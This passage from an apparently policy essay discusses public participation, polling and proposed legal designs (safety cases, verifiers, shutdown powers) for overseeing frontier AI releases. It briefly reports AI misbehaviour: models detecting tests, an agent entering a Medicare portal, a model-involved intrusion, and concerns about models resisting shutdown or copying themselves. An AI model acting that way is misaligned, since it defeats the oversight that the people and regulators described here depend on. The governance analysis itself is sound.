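Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, are more hopeful. They regard Meta's forums and Anthropic's public constitution as early steps, and propose "Democracy Levels" that an organisation can use to plan and measure its progress towards democratic decision-making. They think democratic decision-making matters most for decisions that affect society as a whole, which would include releasing a model with dangerous abilities. The levels make it harder for a company to present a survey as shared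 control. They could also make slow progress look better than it is, since a company can stay on a low level for years and still call it a first step.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to collectively challenge decisions that go against the public interest. This would take less effort from most people, who would need to get involved only when something seemed wrong. But people can't challenge a release in advance unless they know about it, and companies usually publish their system cards on launch day.

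### Could ordinary people judge a release?

Most people cannot judge whether a cyber test was well designed. In their review *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024) conclude that AI's opacity makes meaningful public involvement harder. This is a good reason to leave the testing to specialists, but a weaker reason to leave them the whole decision. Knowing how often an attack succeeds does not make someone an expert on how much danger hospital patients should accept. Publix similarly warns that companies can present political choices as purely technical ones.

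People outside the industry also know things that developers do not. A hospital technician, for example, knows which machines still run old software and how long they take to update. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* argues that this local knowledge can make AI more effective and less harmful, as long as organisers think carefully about who takes part and what they may decide. This is a stronger reason to consult particular groups before a release than to consult a cross-section of the public.

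Some test results include details that are too dangerous to publish, but the public often does not need those details. UK AISI published how often Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack but did not publish instructions for the attack, and a panel could discuss a result like that. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when the finding itself would help an attacker, such as an unpatched flaw in widely used software.

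Time is short too, even with the full 30 days that the US executive order allows. A discussion may take only a weekend, but organisers first have to recruit people and prepare balanced briefing material. A developer may also change the model while a panel is considering it. These problems make it hard to consult the public about every launch, but they matter much less if people discuss general rules in advance.

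Seger and colleagues warn that people who volunteer to take part have only a weak claim to speak for others. They prefer sortition, in which organisers choose people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. A lottery only reduces the problem, because people can refuse the invitation, as many did when Meta recruited for its 2023 forum.

It is also unclear which country's public should be asked. A panel of Americans would have left out the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered. This is a serious objection to any national panel that claims to speak for everyone at risk, but it applies just as much to the US government and to the companies. Seger and colleagues suggest drawing participants from the affected region or even the whole world. Only about 40 people in a random world sample of 1,000 would be American, although most frontier developers are American and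 US officials have the most power over them. A global panel would therefore need a company or government willing to follow its advice.

### Do elected governments already speak for the public?

Elected governments have a much stronger claim to represent a country than 1,000 volunteers. They have to weigh AI against everything else the public wants, and voters can replace them. But voters choose candidates on many issues, and they cannot judge a government's decisions on AI releases if those decisions are secret. Comparing government policy with opinion polls is a partial test of whether that policy reflects what the public wants.

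The most useful recent polls, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are American, and both asked about outside checks. A Korean news report, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, says Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. An Arabic report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the full results on the pace of development.

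An Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), covered the speed of AI development and President Trump. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked adult citizens whether the government had done enough. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, gives the exact wording of a question about proof of safety.

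| Subject | Poll and sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Verasight, July 2026, 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Testing | Demand Progress, October 2025, 2,000 adults | Whether companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe" before public release | 76% yes, 12% no, 12% unsure |
| Standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slow development | 86% support |
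| Blocking | Verasight, as above | Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% support |
| Pace | El Balad on the Quinnipiac poll | What should happen to development of powerful AI while its safety is assessed | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
| Pace | Los Angeles Times on the AP-NORC poll, October 2026, US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
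| Trust in companies | El Balad on the Quinnipiac poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none |
| Government | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| Government | Los Angeles Times on the AP-NORC poll | Trump's handling of AI | 67% disapprove |

Polls by different organizations, asking different questions, have found broad support for outside checks, and that support crosses party lines. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. In the AP-NORC poll, though, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

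Smaller differences between the poll results mean less, because question wording affects them. In Demand Progress' published results, the question just before the one on safety asks whether people could use AI dangerously, and mentions biological weapons, nuclear weapons and blackmail. If participants heard the questions in that order, these examples may have raised support for proof of safety. Verasight's question about blocking assumes that the system is risky, but in practice people would disagree about that.

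Answers about competition with China also vary. 최 reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered it important for the United States to stay competitive. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to prioritise competing with China. Some of the difference probably comes from the answer options.

Current US policy on binding rules does not match these polls. The administration prefers voluntary arrangements and let large developers review the draft of its testing framework. Verasight found that 43% of adults thought regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

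But none of these results shows that people want to take part in release decisions themselves. Independent review and a federal power to block models are compatible with Himmelreich's preference for better public agencies. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI. Many people may therefore want the government to have a power they would not trust its present leaders to use well.

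### What the midterm elections showed

Voters had a chance to act on these views in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56%, but says the question covered both AI and data centres.

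A voter can oppose a data centre without having any opinion on model releases. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, though one of them wanted AI to be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

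Views on data centres are still connected to views on AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres in their communities, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were also more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, so it cannot show how many votes the issue changed.

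AI was not the main issue either. In exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), voters most often chose the economy from a list as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. About six in ten said Trump was a factor in their House vote. These figures don't support the view of an investment analyst, quoted by Free Press Journal, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

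Voters had a more direct say in local ballot contests, where they sided against the data-centre industry in 40 of 41. According to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of these measures were in Ohio, they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, and they were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. No voter got to decide whether a company should need approval before releasing a model.

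The result may still lead to such a rule. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI, but that it is unclear what legislators will do with it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. But some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' work.

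### What people might think after a discussion

People can answer a poll in a few seconds, without any consequences for themselves. The questions in the table omit how long a review would last, who would carry it out and what users would lose in the meantime. Someone who supports testing in general might oppose a three-month delay to a model that could help a hospital find flaws in its software.

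A considered judgement is an opinion that someone holds after hearing the main arguments and thinking about the drawbacks. It is better evidence of what people would want from a real policy. At Meta's 2023 forum, support for the proposals described earlier changed by between 1 and 15 percentage points, though some of this change might have happened without the discussion.

If opinions on releases moved by similar amounts, most Americans would still support independent review, since a 15-point fall from Verasight's 89% would leave 74%. The ranking of pausing development against slowing it down is much less secure, because a nine-point shift from one answer to the other could reverse it. People might also change their minds more about releases than about chatbots, since few have ever had to think about who should get a dangerous model first.

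The direction of the change is hard to predict. Participants in Meta's forum became slightly more positive about AI, but they were discussing how chatbots should behave, not whether to release a model. A group that heard from UK AISI's testers about simulated attacks might become more cautious, while one that heard from a hospital waiting for better security tools might want a faster release.

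## How could outsiders be given a formal role in release decisions?

Polls show that many people want outside checks on AI. To work, such a check needs rules on what the developer hands over, who judges it, how long they have and what happens if the developer disagrees. Proposals range from only giving the government more information to barring a company from releasing a model until an authority accepts its evidence.

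### Confidential reports and safety cases

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society. Officials could use confidential reports to prepare defences and write better rules, and companies might admit more in them than in a public system card. The EU and California already require some reports of this kind. The company would still make the final decision on any disputed release.

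A regulator could be given the power to approve or reject a release based on the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The developer starts with a claim, such as that criminals could not use the model to shut down a power grid, then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy despite being capable of serious harm.

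The regulator looks for the weakest step in the company's argument. Suppose a company argues that its filters stop 99% of attacks and its account monitoring catches 90%. If the two protections fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through (0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001). If the same technique evades both, as many as one in 100 could get through. A regulator could refuse the release until the company had tested the two protections together.

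Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. An operator must get the regulator to accept its safety case before it can run a platform. The method puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the evidence. It works less well for AI, because engineers understand the spread of a gas leak much better than the behavior of a model, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

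The nearest American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill has not become law, and it would require developers to have their models tested but not require the models to pass.

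### Private certifiers

Dean Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, assess developers that choose to take part. If a body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law. Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost, methods and technical standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

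Legal protection gives companies a strong reason to join, but some victims of misuse would lose a way to get compensation. Competition among certifiers could also encourage the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic warns about. Much therefore depends on how strictly the government supervises the certifiers.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, uses private verifiers but offers developers much less in return. The signed law leaves out two proposals from earlier versions of the bill. The first could have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The second, from a later version, would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

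The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that followed the standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess if the payment does not depend on the result. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and independence, but the report need not include findings about particular models.

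Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, on the same day, according to CIO Dive. Together the two laws could produce the qualified testers that any stricter system would need, but they do not give those testers a say in release decisions.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in frontier developers. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Neither pledge is legally binding, and it is unclear how much of its pledge either company has carried out.

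An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal use, and so report findings while the company can still easily change its plans. But access does not determine whose view prevails when the evaluator and the company disagree. An evaluator who is allowed to report only to the company's managers has less influence than one who can also go to a regulator. If the company can end the arrangement at any time, it may never hear the most unwelcome findings.

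Evaluators may also depend on the company for expensive resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. McNerney's office, says that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, including work by a model from the same family as the attackers. This isn't evidence that METR softened its findings, but it shows that an outside investigator may need the cooperation of the company it is investigating, unless a law or an independent fund provides for the work.

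### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill. It covers one part of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The bill's strictest duties apply to companies that in three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and also examines models the company uses only internally. It sends its reports to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.

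The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is partly a question of values, but the bill assigns it to technical specialists. They cannot block a release themselves. If they find an "imminent catastrophic risk", they must refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and would not have to warn the company if the danger were too urgent. The company could request a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. This would be the only procedure federal officials could use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

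These rules would have covered the suspension of Fable 5 only if Howard Lutnick had acted on that ground. An administration could try to avoid them by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to a model. Until a final order followed, a company could also challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A restriction as short as the one on Anthropic could therefore still end without court review.

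The FRONTIER Act would also widen incident reporting. Unlike California's SB 53, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion within 72 hours.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no law now guarantees that companies can shut these systems down. The secretary could act only after an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people. A worrying test result before launch would not be enough, because the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing.

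Both bills date from 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as awaiting action in House committees. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### California's November proposals

A November report from California's government, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state go further than its existing laws by setting safety standards and having large developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

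The state could order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

According to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the developer would be responsible first for containing a problem, and the state would step in if the developer could not or would not act. Developers would need to agree on plans with their cloud providers for stopping training and disabling AI agents. Independent testers would check regularly that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The report acknowledges that the state would struggle to shut down models already running on other people's servers.

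According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report also recommends giving the state the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This would let the state intervene before a model is finished and ready for release.

In late November, Newsom wanted legislators to act on the proposals within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them. California has no power to order such a shutdown until the legislature passes the proposals.

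Congress could also override much of the plan. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside verification and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. That list does not include emergency shutdowns, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the verifiers who would tell it when to use that power.

### The designs compared

| Design | What the developer provides | Who judges | Time limit | If they disagree | Appeal | What the public sees |
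|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Safety-critical information | Officials, who can only advise | Set by the law that adopts it | The company decides | No decision to appeal | Little |
| Safety-case approval | A structured argument and its evidence | A regulator | Set by law | No release | Normally a court or tribunal | Perhaps a summary |
| Ball's certification | Evidence that it meets a heightened standard of care | A private body that the government oversees | Could vary by body | The company does without legal protection | Could try another body | Could vary by body |
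| SB 813 | Whatever it agrees with a verifier | A verifier that the state designates | None | The company decides | No decision to appeal | The criteria for verifiers |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to staff, systems and unreleased models | The evaluator | Continuous | The company decides, unless it has agreed otherwise | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records and access | A licensed verifier; the commerce secretary in an emergency | Reports at least every six months | The company decides, unless the secretary issues an order | A hearing, then a federal court after a final order | A summary and redacted report within 30 days |
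| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident report within 15 days | The homeland security secretary | Five days to answer a company's petition | The order stays in force | A petition within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days | Little; Congress gets a report |
| California's proposals | Access for verifiers; incident reports within 48 hours | Licensed verifiers; state officials in an emergency | Shutdown orders take effect at once | The order stays in force unless a court suspends it | A court | Not yet settled |

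### How could the public take part?

None of these designs gives the public a vote on a release, but people could help write the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks through the normal federal process, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and considers them before deciding. A company could do the same with its own framework. Anyone can comment, but developers and well-funded groups have more time and expertise.

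A citizens' assembly avoids some of this imbalance by choosing members by lottery and giving them time to hear evidence. The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent system of assemblies since 2019. Its parliament must discuss their recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

A frontier developer could make a similar promise. Each year an independent organiser might bring together 100 people to consider who should get early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, or how much outside testing it needs. The company would have to publish a written answer to every recommendation within, say, 60 days, a step that Meta's forums on chatbots lacked. It could still reject a recommendation, and nobody could appeal, but outsiders could compare its reasons with what it did at its next launch.

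Governments can use public deliberation too. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Newsom ordered California's agencies earlier in 2026 to use the findings of Engaged California, a state programme for public discussion, in their work on AI. This gives participants some influence over state policy but none over a company's decision to release a model.

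A developer could also reserve seats for members of the public on a board that reviews releases. These members could see confidential test results that a large assembly could not. But two public members on a board of nine would lose whenever the other seven voted against them, and confidentiality might prevent them from explaining their objections publicly.

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to give outsiders power over a technology company's decisions. Since 2020 it has reviewed Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust and must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, and Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

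The board has overruled Meta on matters the company cared about. In 2021 it upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but objected that the suspension had no time limit, and Meta changed it to two years. The board has had less power over general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for making the changes hastily.

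Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can bind itself to accept outsiders' decisions on particular cases. It is weaker evidence that members of the public could fill such a role, because its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, and Meta helped choose the first members. Most of its cases also concern decisions Meta has already made, whereas a board for AI releases would have to rule before launch. A wrong decision about a release could also cost the company far more than restoring a deleted post.

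### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer has finished a model with strong cyber skills. Government testers got it to complete a simulated attack in six of 10 attempts with its filters off. The company then made 100 attempts with the filters on, and none succeeded. The testers reply that the true success rate could still be about 3%, and that a skilled attacker would try methods the company did not. A rival will launch a similar model in seven days.

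Under confidential reporting, the company sends both sets of results to officials, who can warn hospitals and urge the company to wait. The company can still launch before its rival, and probably will if it believes its own test. The public learns about the dispute only if the company or the government discloses it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends on whether the risk is imminent. If the verifier decides that the new tests only invalidate its earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to report this, and the company has another seven to reply. The company can launch in the meantime. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the launch on day three. If the company requested a hearing that day, it would get a decision by day 33. The rival could launch on day seven unless the secretary had grounds for a separate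 order against it.

With safety-case approval, the company cannot launch until the regulator accepts its argument that the model is safe. The disagreement over the filters counts against the company, because the company has to prove that they work. The regulator might ask for 1,000 more attempts by outside attackers, or approve a limited preview for hospitals and banks. If the rival needs approval too, both companies are under less pressure to launch quickly. If the rival is abroad and plans to publish its model's weights, the regulator has to decide whether delaying the company's launch still protects anyone.

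A citizens' assembly could not meet in time to help with this decision. But if an earlier assembly had recommended that hospitals get such models first, and the company had accepted the recommendation in writing, then under any of the three designs the company would have to keep its promise or break it publicly.
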